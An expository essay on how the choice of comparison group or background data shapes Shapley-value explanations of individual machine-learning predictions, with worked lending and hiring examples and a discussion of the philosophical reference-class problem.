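# The choice of comparison group in explanations of individual machine-learning predictions

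## What does it mean to explain one prediction by comparison with others?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns an output, called the prediction. For a lender, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and recently opened accounts, and the prediction might be the probability that the applicant will default. Some models are simple enough for a person to read, but neural networks and large collections of decision trees usually are not. Researchers have built many methods for describing how such models use their inputs without having to read the models themselves.

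A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset, such as which features matter most to its predictions of default. A local explanation describes why the model made one prediction, such as the result for a particular applicant or patient. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) placed 26 methods of both kinds in a single framework and described local explanation as the most active area of research at the time. A feature that hardly matters across the dataset can still determine an individual prediction, so neither kind of explanation can replace the other.

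Most local explanations take the form of attributions. An attribution is the amount by which one feature raised or lowered a particular prediction, relative to some reference. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a 50-square-metre apartment on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The average prediction for all apartments is €310,000. The explanation might be that the park added €30,000, the floor area added €10,000, the second floor made no difference, and the cat ban subtracted €50,000. These amounts sum to minus €10,000, the difference between the prediction for this apartment and the average prediction.

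The average apartment is easy to overlook here, but every one of the four numbers depends on it. The dependence is plainest in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If feature $j$ has weight $\beta_j$ and value $x_j$, its attribution is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j - \beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ is the feature's average over the data. The first term belongs to the apartment and the second comes entirely from the other apartments.

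The comparison group, or reference class, is the set of cases with which a prediction is compared. Mathematically, it is a reference distribution from which a method can draw values. Programmers often call this background data. Some methods instead use a baseline, which is a single real or invented input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the usual baselines in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, including a row of zeros, the population mean and a blurred image. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, needs a baseline, for example, because it adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input.

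A counterfactual, unlike an attribution, is an input similar to the explained one that receives a different prediction, such as the same loan application with less debt that is approved. People easily read attributions as counterfactuals. Molnar warns against this, because a positive attribution for income only describes how the applicant's actual income moved the prediction away from the reference. It does not imply that a higher income would raise the score, let alone by how much.

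### Leaving a feature out

One way to measure what the park contributed is to remove it from the model's input and see how the predicted price changes. But the model cannot run with an input missing, so some value has to fill the park's place. Lundberg and Lee (2017) met this problem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, now a widely used family of methods and software for computing attributions. They wrote that "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values".

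A program cannot remove part of a photograph without putting something in its place. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes how practitioners cover the region with black, a random colour, noise or a blurred copy. These fillers are supposed to be meaningless, but they may still affect the model's prediction. In one example from the paper, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave wrong answers such as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling" once parts of the picture were missing, whether those parts were the most important, the least important or random ones.

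For tabular data, a feature treated as unknown usually takes its value from another row. Molnar gives the example of measuring what a cat ban adds to an apartment's predicted price when the model already has the park and the floor area. He draws another apartment at random, which is on the first floor and allows cats. Because the floor is treated as unknown, the explained apartment is moved to the first floor, and the model predicts €310,000. Replacing the cat ban with the other apartment's rule as well raises the prediction to €320,000, so the ban contributed minus €10,000 on this draw. The figure depends on which apartment is drawn, so the method repeats the draw many times and averages the results.

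Training a separate model for every subset of the features avoids the need for replacement values, but ten features would require about a thousand models. As Covert and colleagues point out, the predictions for partial inputs would also no longer come from the model that needed explaining. Most methods instead keep the one model and supply replacement values.

Those values come from a comparison group, even if nobody deliberately chose one. In SHAP for tree-based models, for example, a user may leave the background data empty. According to the documentation, the software then uses a record, stored inside the model, of how many training examples went down each path of each tree. A loan officer who accepts that default has compared the applicant with the people in the lender's training data. For users who do supply a background set, the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random samples but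 doesn't specify which population to sample from.

### The Shapley value

Replacement makes it possible to state what the model "predicts" from only some of the features. The rule that does so is the value function, $v$. Let $x$ be the explained case, $f$ the model, $S$ a set of features that keep their own values, and $\bar S$ the rest. The commonest value function draws a reference case $r$ from a reference distribution $D$, takes the features in $\bar S$ from $r$, and averages the model's output over many draws:

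$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\big].$$

When $S$ is empty, this is the average prediction for the comparison group. When $S$ contains every feature, it is the prediction for $x$ itself. The attributions must add up to the difference between these two values.

For that division most methods borrow from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. Here the features take the place of the participants and the prediction takes the place of the proceeds. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

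$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already in place. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the $d$ features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Equivalently, one starts from a reference case, switches the features to the explained case's values one at a time in a random order, and records how much the prediction changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is switched, taken over all orders. The average is needed because features interact, so the effect of a switch depends on which others have already happened.

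The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature and passes a million with twenty features, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey place the limit of exact calculation. With more features than that, programs use only a sample of the subsets.

With two features the sum shrinks to two terms, which *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes out as

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)] + [v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]\big\},$$

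and likewise for $\phi_2$ with the labels exchanged. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, supply a good case to try it on. A removal firm's model scores applicants 1 (hire) or 0 (do not hire), and it gives a 1 only to men who are good lifters. In the applicant pool 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are neither male nor good lifters. The applicant to explain is a man who lifts well, with a score of 1. Taking the whole pool as the comparison group gives these values:

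| Features kept at the applicant's own values | Average score, $v(S)$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Half the pool scores 1 |
| Male | 0.5 | Half the pool lifts well |
| Good lifter | 0.9 | Nine in ten of the pool are men |
| Both | 1 | The applicant's actual score |

Being male gets ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.05. Lifting gets ½[(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.45. The two add up to 0.5, the applicant's score minus the pool's average.

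Sex receives only 0.05, a tenth of the credit, even though this model never hires a woman. The arithmetic is correct, because in a pool that is nine-tenths male, being male hardly distinguishes this applicant from the others. But someone auditing the model for discrimination would be badly misled if they took 0.05 as a measure of how much the model relies on sex.

### What the axioms settle

The standard argument for Shapley values is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

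- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the reference.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset of the others get equal attributions.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

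The proof is short enough to sketch. Take a very simple value function, worth 1 if all the features in some set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ never add anything, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. Those inside $T$ are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them $1/|T|$. Now, any value function that starts from zero is a weighted sum of simple ones like this, and linearity carries the answer over to all of them. (Starting from zero costs nothing. One subtracts the reference average from every $v(S)$, and the differences in the formula stay as they were.)

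The argument starts from a given value function $v$. The axioms constrain how to divide $v$, but not how to construct it. In the hiring example, the model treats its two features alike and the applicant has a "yes" on both. Symmetry still does not require equal attributions, because it applies to $v$, and in the table "male" is worth 0.5 on its own while "good lifter" is worth 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace the problem to this difference between the model and the value function that someone builds from it.

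Merrick and Taly ran several established methods on the same applicant, computing each exactly to avoid sampling error. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee first defined it, gave 0.028 to being male and 0.472 to lifting. KernelSHAP, the practical version from the same paper, gave the 0.05 and 0.45 worked out above. An older method, IME, gave 0.375 to each. All of these are Shapley values, and each set meets the four axioms for its own value function.

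Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety renders the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little strong, because the theorem does ensure that two analysts who agree on a value function will arrive at the same explanation. But it doesn't help them agree on a value function. Lundberg and Lee already state their own uniqueness theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed rule for turning a partial input into a full one, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) likewise assumes such a rule before proving that the explanation is unique. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that different background distributions define different value functions, and so different target quantities. The results may therefore disagree even when both computations are perfect.

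### Choosing the group and filling in the features

Building a value function requires choosing which cases form the comparison group and how to combine their values with those of the explained case. People often treat these as a single decision.

The methods that Merrick and Taly compared differ in both respects. KernelSHAP and IME both fill in missing features with reference values regardless of the applicant's other features, but they take those values from different pools. KernelSHAP uses the actual applicant pool, while IME uses an imaginary one in which every combination of features is equally common. The original SHAP uses the same pool as KernelSHAP but fills in features differently. Once the applicant counts as a good lifter, it draws the missing sex only from good lifters, all of whom are men, so the value of "good lifter" alone is 1 rather than 0.9. Sarpong and Commey call KernelSHAP's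 method either marginal or interventional filling-in. It ignores correlations between the known and missing features, while the original SHAP uses conditional filling-in, which takes them into account.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a system that explains network intrusion alarms in separate steps. The system first chooses a comparison group of harmless records from the training data, so that each explanation contrasts a suspicious connection with ordinary traffic. In the KernelSHAP version, it then combines the suspicious record with a harmless one and repairs the hybrid so that it satisfies a set of built-in checks before the model scores it. The versions for trees and neural networks use the same harmless records but skip the repair and fill in features in their own ways, so a user could keep the same group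 and still get different attributions.

Choosing a comparison group and choosing how to fill in missing features are not fully separate decisions, because conditional filling-in narrows the group with each known feature by excluding cases that do not share it. Still, the two decisions call for different kinds of argument. Whether a hybrid record could exist is largely a question about the data, while whether to compare a penguin with all penguins or only with its own species depends on what someone wants to know. In Molnar's chapter, this choice makes body weight the main reason for the model's prediction of the penguin's sex.

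Should the comparison group be everyone, the people who got the other outcome, or the people most similar to the case being explained? Does the answer depend on who is asking, and is any reference neutral enough that they don't have to choose? How much does the choice affect what people learn from an explanation or what they do afterward?

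## Why does the explanation change when the comparison group changes?

The simplest comparison group has one member. If an analyst compares one apartment with one other, the features they share get a score of zero, because switching them doesn't change the predicted price. The scores of the remaining features add up to the difference between the two predicted prices. With marginal filling-in, an explanation against a thousand apartments is the average of a thousand such comparisons, and this averaging explains most of what happens when the group changes.

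### One comparison at a time

Merrick and Taly call the comparison with one member a single-reference game, "game" being the game theorists' word for a value function. With $x$ for the explained case, $r$ for the reference and $f$ for the model, it is

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) - f(r).$$

The value $v_r(S)$ is 0 when every feature comes from the reference, and $f(x) - f(r)$ when every feature comes from the explained case. For a whole group with distribution $D$, subtracting the group's average prediction from the value function makes it start from 0 too. The result is the average of the single-reference value functions: $v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}[v_r(S)]$.

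By Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1, the attributions average in the same way. To prove it, write $w_S$ for the Shapley weight of the set $S$. This weight depends only on how many features $S$ contains, so it is the same for every reference, and the averaging can move outside the sum:

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \sum_S w_S\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_S w_S\big(v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\phi_i(v_r)\big].$$

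The result in this form does not cover conditional filling-in, where different sets $S$ average over different references.

The hiring example illustrates the proposition. The applicant is a man who lifts well, and the model hires only such men. Compared with another man who lifts well (50% of the pool), both features get 0. Compared with a man who lifts badly (40%), lifting gets 1 and being male gets 0. Compared with someone who is neither male nor a good lifter (10%), each feature gets ½. Averaged over the pool, being male gets 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 and lifting gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.45, which are KernelSHAP's figures.

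IME's figures come from the same comparisons with different weights. In its imaginary pool, each combination of features has a quarter of the weight. One combination is good lifters who are not male, and compared with them, being male gets the full 1. The average for being male is then ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.375.

### How much there is to explain

By efficiency, the attributions from one comparison add up to $f(x) - f(r)$. Averaging over the group gives

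$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}[f(r)].$$

The prediction $f(x)$ does not change when the comparison group changes, but the group's mean prediction usually does. Pliatsika proves as a lemma in *We need to explain our explanations* that the totals explained against two groups differ by exactly the difference between the groups' mean predictions. For example, a student with a B+ has a shortfall to explain when compared with A+ students and a surplus when compared with students who failed. Most of the feature contributions may well change sign between the two explanations, even though the student's grade is the same.

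However, the total does not determine how much each feature contributes to it. Two comparison groups can have the same mean prediction and still lead to different explanations.

### One applicant, several reasons

Suppose a lender computes a score as 5 × income + 2 × years in the job − 4 × debts, and accepts anyone who scores 16 or more. An applicant with an income of 4, three years in the job and debts of 3 scores 20 + 6 − 12 = 14, so the lender rejects the application. Eight people have applied before.

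The model is linear, so the order of switching makes no difference, and each attribution is once more the weight times the gap between the applicant's own value and the reference value. The single comparisons come out as follows:

| Past applicant (income, years, debts) | Score | Income | Years in job | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1), refused | 8 | +10 | +4 | −8 | +6 |
| (3, 2, 4), refused | 3 | +5 | +2 | +4 | +11 |
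| (2, 5, 2), refused | 12 | +10 | −4 | −4 | +2 |
| (3, 2, 2), refused | 11 | +5 | +2 | −4 | +3 |
| (4, 4, 3), accepted | 16 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (3, 6, 2), accepted | 19 | +5 | −6 | −4 | −5 |
| (8, 3, 2), accepted | 38 | −20 | 0 | −4 | −24 |
| (7, 1, 4), accepted | 21 | −15 | +4 | +4 | −7 |

An explanation against any group of these people is the average of the corresponding rows:

| Comparison group | Mean (income, years, debts) | Mean score | Income | Years in job | Debts | Total |
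|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | (4, 3, 2.5) | 16 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| The four accepted | (5.5, 3.5, 2.75) | 23.5 | −7.5 | −1 | −1 | −9.5 |
| The two accepted with scores of 16 to 19 | (3.5, 5, 2.5) | 17.5 | +2.5 | −4 | −2 | −3.5 |
| The four refused | (2.5, 2.5, 2.25) | 8.5 | +7.5 | +1 | −3 | +5.5 |

Compared with all eight, debts are the only reason for the applicant's low score. Compared with the accepted applicants, income is by far the main reason. Compared with the two who were only just accepted, the reason is time in the job, and the applicant's income raised the score. Most of this change is due to two high earners, with incomes of 8 and 7, who pull the accepted group's average income well above the applicant's. Without them, the applicant earns more than the group's average.

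None of these answers is wrong, but an applicant would pay off debts, look for a higher salary, or stay put for a couple of years, depending on which one they acted on.

The example also shows that two comparison groups can give the same total shortfall but different explanations of it. Comparing the applicant only with (4, 4, 3) leaves 2 points to explain, the same as comparing against all eight, but the whole shortfall then comes from time in the job and none of it from debts.

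In a linear model, the comparison group affects an explanation only through its feature means. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that comparing a case with an invented case with the group's average features therefore gives the same result as comparing it with the whole group. Changing the group also shifts a given feature's attribution by the same amount for every applicant. Moving from all eight past applicants to the accepted ones lowers every applicant's income attribution by 5 × (5.5 − 4) = 7.5.

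Similar reversals occur with real models. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained one customer's credit prediction three times, comparing the customer with all customers, with those who had repaid and with those who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature in the first two explanations. In the third, it ranked below the number of payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit, and the attribution for revolving credit changed sign. The first two explanations were very similar, as the decomposition predicts, because customers who had repaid were the large majority and so supplied most of the single comparisons. Several reasons also gained weight when Merrick and Taly compared a refused Lending Club borrower with accepted borrowers only.

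The same feature can raise a prediction relative to one comparison group and lower it relative to a stronger one. Woźnica and colleagues also explained the predicted market value of Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper whose reflexes are rated 82 in their football dataset. When he was compared with all players, his reflexes raised his predicted value more than any other feature did, as expected given that most players are not goalkeepers. His reflexes still raised it, but by less, when he was compared with all goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers.

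In Pliatsika's milder case, a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) predicted whether a 28-year-old federal employee with an associate's degree earned more than $50,000. Her schooling mattered much more in the explanation when the comparison group changed from the whole population to full-time federal employees with at least the same degree. Selecting the group by education and employer raised its average schooling and also shifted the averages of features correlated with schooling, so a choice made with one feature in mind can change the attributions of several.

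### When feature means are not enough

Most models that need explaining are not linear, and for them a group's average member is no substitute for the group. Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and explain its prediction of 4 at the point (2, 2). Against the single reference (1, 1), whose prediction is 1, the two-feature Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{[2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1] + [2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 2]\big\} = 1.5,$$

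and $\phi_2$ is also 1.5 because the features are interchangeable.

If an equal mix of (0, 2) and (2, 0) replaces that reference, the feature means are still 1 and 1. Against (0, 2), only the first feature differs, so it gets the entire gap of 4. Against (2, 0), only the second feature differs, so it gets 4. Each feature's average attribution is therefore 2. An equal mix of (0, 0) and (2, 2) has the same feature means, but each feature's average attribution is 1.

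The reason is visible in the general formula. Against one reference, the first feature's attribution in this model is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - r_1)(x_2 + r_2)$. Multiplying out and averaging over the group gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1x_2 + x_1\mathbb{E}[r_2] - x_2\mathbb{E}[r_1] - \mathbb{E}[r_1r_2]\big).$$

The last term depends on whether high values of the two features tend to occur together in the group. It is 1 for the single reference, 0 for the first mix and 2 for the second. Two lenders using the same nonlinear model could therefore give the same person different explanations, even if their past applicants have the same average income and average debt.

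Interactions also make the result sensitive to where a single reference lies. Sarpong and Commey explain the same product at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature differs between the reference and the input. They regard both answers as valid, since each explains a different comparison.

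This affected DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, which originally compared every case with one reference, the average of all inputs. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) proved that obtaining the SHAP values for a group requires computing attributions against each member separately and then averaging them. They reach Merrick and Taly's result by writing out the averages over references and over orderings, then swapping the order in which the two are taken. For the product above, the original DeepSHAP would return 1.5 and 1.5 for all three groups.

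### When comparisons cancel

Averaging can also make an important feature look irrelevant. Income's attribution was exactly 0 against all eight past applicants, although income has the largest weight in the lender's formula and the largest attribution, ignoring signs, in six of the eight single comparisons. Its attribution averaged +7.5 against the refused applicants, who earned less than the applicant, and −7.5 against the accepted ones, who earned more, so the two halves cancelled.

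Merrick and Taly found the same thing in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The model predicted 210 rentals for nine o'clock on a May evening, against an average of 151. Temperature received an attribution of 47 and the hour only 3. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the single comparisons, but anyone reading the overall explanation would conclude that the time of day hardly affects demand. The hour's overall attribution was small because nine in the evening is busier than some hours and quieter than others, and these differences nearly balanced across the whole dataset.

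The figure of 3 correctly measures how much the hour moved this prediction from the average prediction, but it is a poor guide to whether the hour mattered. Merrick and Taly recommend at least checking the spread of the individual comparisons, for instance by plotting them, before trusting their mean. A method that computes these comparisons one by one to get the mean can also find their spread with almost no extra computation.

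### Grouping the references

If the comparisons differ too much for one average, an obvious remedy is to report several. Merrick and Taly compute the attributions against each reference, then use k-means, a standard clustering method, to group references that give similar attributions. They then compute a separate average for each cluster.

For the bicycle model, this separates the hour's positive and negative effects, which had cancelled out. The hour's attribution is +140 relative to a cluster with an average prediction of 28 rentals, and −247 relative to one with an average of 375. Merrick and Taly do not label the clusters, but the first is presumably the middle of the night and the second the rush hour.

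Their fuller example uses the Adult Income dataset, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They picked a highly educated person with a surprisingly low score of about 0.06. In the table, "Relationship" means the person's position in the household.

| Comparison group | Everyone | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
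| Share of references | 100% | 10.2% | 55.3% | 4.4% | 28.0% | 2.1% |
| Mean score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Marital status | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Education | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.47 |
| Capital gain | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Relationship | −0.04 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Age | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

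In every column, the mean score and the five attributions add up to the same 0.06. More than half of the references are in cluster 2, where people score about as low as the explained person, so there is almost no difference to explain. Including them in the overall average mainly reduces the weight of the other comparisons. Education's attribution is −0.01 against everyone, but that figure combines +0.08 against cluster 4 with −0.47 against cluster 5 and −0.15 against cluster 1.

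Cluster 3 contains people with large capital gains and scores close to 1. More than 90% of the dataset has no capital gains, so this pattern almost disappears from the average. With IME's imaginary pool, capital gain dominates the explanation, with an attribution of −0.79. IME draws values evenly from the whole range, which gives nearly every invented person a capital gain. The explained person therefore looks unusual for having none, although most real people have none either.

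The clusters are useful for finding patterns but incomplete as explanations. Merrick and Taly chose the number of clusters, five, arbitrarily. With one cluster, the method returns the ordinary average, and with as many clusters as references, it returns every comparison separately. Because the clusters group people who produce similar attributions, a cluster may have no simple description, and telling the person concerned that they were "compared with cluster 4" would not give them a reason.

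*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) avoids that problem by clustering people by age and sex instead of by their attributions. The paper's neural network used data from a US health survey to predict whether a person would die within fifteen years. When a 74-year-old man was compared with everyone in the survey, age and sex contributed most to the explanation, because the survey included many women and younger people. When he was compared with older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity became much more important, because he was more active than most of them.

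Chen and colleagues then hid features in order of their attributions, replacing each with the average for older men, and observed how the predictions changed. Attributions computed against older men identified the influential features better than those computed against everyone. This is good evidence that the attributions explain the predictions relative to older men, but it can't show that older men were the right comparison, because the test fills in older men's values.

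More recently, *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for readable groups. It divides the data into regions, much as a decision tree does, choosing the splits that bring different explanation methods closest to agreement. One of its toy models contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is equally often 1 and −1 and $x_1$ averages zero. Over the whole dataset, $x_1$ taken alone has an average effect of zero. Its effect is $3x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = -1$.

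Unlike Merrick and Taly's clusters, these regions come with a description. But narrowing the group to the region $x_2 = 1$ removes the cancellation by holding constant the feature that caused it. As a result, $x_2$ gets an attribution of zero there, even though it determines whether $x_1$ raises or lowers the prediction. The mortality example has the same drawback.

### What stays the same

With marginal filling-in, a feature that the model ignores gets an attribution of zero against every comparison group. Switching that feature from the reference's value to the explained case's value cannot change the prediction, so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero for each reference, and the average over the group is zero too. This is Merrick and Taly's Proposition 2.

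Sundararajan and Najmi checked this on a model of diabetes progression in 442 patients. The linear model had ten available features but used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. When they filled in missing features from a baseline, the other seven features got zero attribution. Conditional filling-in gave those seven non-zero attributions because they carry information about the three the model uses.

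A non-zero attribution in even one comparison proves that the model uses the feature, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores it, as the example of the loan applicant's income shows. If every reference is a man, a male applicant's sex gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model never hires a woman. An auditor who wants to know whether the removal firm's model uses sex therefore needs references of both sexes and should look at the individual comparisons before averaging them.

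## What do philosophy and psychology say about choosing a comparison?

To estimate how likely a man is to die within a year, a statistician must decide which people count as similar to him, then look up how often such people die within a year. Philosophers call this choice of group the reference-class problem. Insurers, doctors and courts faced it long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. The problem concerns prediction rather than explanation, but people have been proposing rules for choosing the group for more than a century.

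### One person, many frequencies

The English logician John Venn gave the classic statement of the problem in the nineteenth century. Everyone has indefinitely many attributes and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and nothing about the person determines which class is the right one. Venn imagined a John Smith who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. Smith's odds depend on which class is used, even though all three averages may be correct.

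Venn thought the difficulty was mild when one class lies inside another. A statistician can then prefer the smaller class, as long as it holds enough people for a stable average. The problem is harder when the classes only overlap. In another of Venn's invented examples, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). If nobody has collected figures for English consumptives, an English consumptive cannot tell from the data whether he should go.

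*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) discusses Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice doesn't help with the Madeira example, because neither class is narrower than the other. Reichenbach also left "reliable" vague, and without that condition the narrowest class is always the one containing only the person in question.

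An American court once relied on such a class. Charles Shonubi was arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried over eight trips. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 by eight, but the resulting judgment did not stand, for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. The class could instead have been all smugglers at that airport, or toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since that was Shonubi's day job. Cheng's *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* warns that if no principle favours one class over another, people can manipulate statistics in court by choosing the class. The same worry applies to a lender that picks its comparison group after seeing which reasons each group produces.

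Wesley Salmon proposed counting only the attributes that make a difference. Within a class $A$, an attribute $C$ is statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

Buchholz describes the proposal as dividing the broadest class by every attribute known to be relevant, and by no others, then using the resulting class that contains the person. Salmon called such a class homogeneous. For a forty-year-old man who smokes heavily, the class should take smoking into account because smoking changes the survival rate. Hair colour presumably doesn't affect that rate, so dividing by it would only throw away data.

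But finding out whether an attribute is relevant requires statistics about the combined class, and those are missing in the case of the English consumptive. Alan Hájek describes this circularity more generally in his *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023). He says that the right class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, but that it is unclear what counts as relevant without already having probabilities.

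Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem arises even if probabilities aren't equated with frequencies. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency has to say which features of the situation produce the tendency, and someone who thinks of it as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis has to say which evidence. A subjectivist, who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the question by requiring only that beliefs be consistent, but then can't explain why one person's probabilities are a better guide to action than another's. Hájek responds by treating conditional probability as basic, so that a probability is always a probability given something. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that changing the interpretation of probability leaves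 the real difficulty of understanding what objective considerations should constrain belief about an individual.

### Can a neural network choose the class?

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can overcome the problem in some settings. He treats each input feature as an attribute that helps define a class, so a network with thousands of features starts from a very narrow class, and a large dataset makes its predictions reliable. In classical statistics, a model with that many features would tend to overfit, matching accidents in its training data and predicting new cases badly. But large networks often match their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well.

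His explanation combines two tendencies in training. Minimising error makes the network use every feature that helps, because otherwise the error could fall further. The usual training algorithm also favours solutions with small weights, which he takes to push the weights on unhelpful features towards zero. He concludes that together these tendencies select all and only the relevant features, as homogeneity requires.

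Buchholz restricts this claim to prediction from data with many features. He accepts that it fails when training produces a poor solution, and that it assumes the network works reliably, although small changes to the input can cause errors in several kinds of network. He does not extend the claim to explanation, because an explanation needs classes that people can understand.

Even within those limits, the inference from small weights to relevant features is weak. For example, suppose a linear model has two features, only the first of which matters, and is trained on a single example in which both features and the outcome are 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the example perfectly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is ½ and ½, which is what gradient descent finds when it starts from zero, so the irrelevant feature gets half the weight. The model then predicts 0 for a new case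 with the values 1 and −1, when the correct answer is 1.

One training example is an extreme shortage, but Buchholz does have in mind a setting with more features than examples. A real network that predicts new cases well has done better than this toy model, but its accuracy doesn't prove that it has discarded everything irrelevant. Two networks can also be equally accurate overall and disagree about one person, who then again has two answers and no rule for choosing between them.

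An explanation needs a comparison group that differs from the case in some respect that matters, whereas the best class for a prediction resembles the case as closely as possible. Even a perfectly homogeneous class would therefore not help with explanation. If a network found such a class for a loan applicant, made up of people who match the applicant on everything the model uses, they would all receive the applicant's own prediction. There would be no difference to explain, and with marginal filling-in every attribution would be zero.

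### Fact and foil

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as incomplete until the alternatives are clear. His example, which *Explanation's Many Contrasts* takes up, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Hunger may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate it rather than a pear.

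Van Fraassen calls the fact to be explained the topic, and the set of alternatives, including the topic, the contrast class. A question also has a relevance relation, which determines what sort of factor can count as an answer. In his story about a tower, the tower's height and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. But a housemaid says the owner chose that height so that the shadow would fall on a particular terrace, and for someone asking about the owner's reasons, the shadow explains the tower's height.

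Peter Lipton called the two sides of the contrast the fact and the foil. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), he proposed that explaining why the fact occurred rather than the foil requires a cause of the fact with no corresponding event in the history of the foil's absence. For example, paresis is a late complication of syphilis that most people with syphilis never develop. If Jones has paresis and Smith does not, and only Jones had syphilis, then syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, even though Jones was unlikely to develop it. Syphilis does not explain why Jones has paresis rather than someone else who had syphilis but never developed paresis, because both of them had syphilis.

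Germund Hesslow applied a similar idea to the choice among causes in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988). Any event has countless causes, yet people usually mention one or two. Hesslow argued that people are explaining a difference between the object and some comparison objects, and that they select the causes that account for this difference. If a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette in it, the cigarette explains why the barn burned that day and not the day before. The dry straw explains why it burned when other barns, where people dropped cigarettes on damp straw, did not. People don't mention oxygen because it was present in all of these cases.

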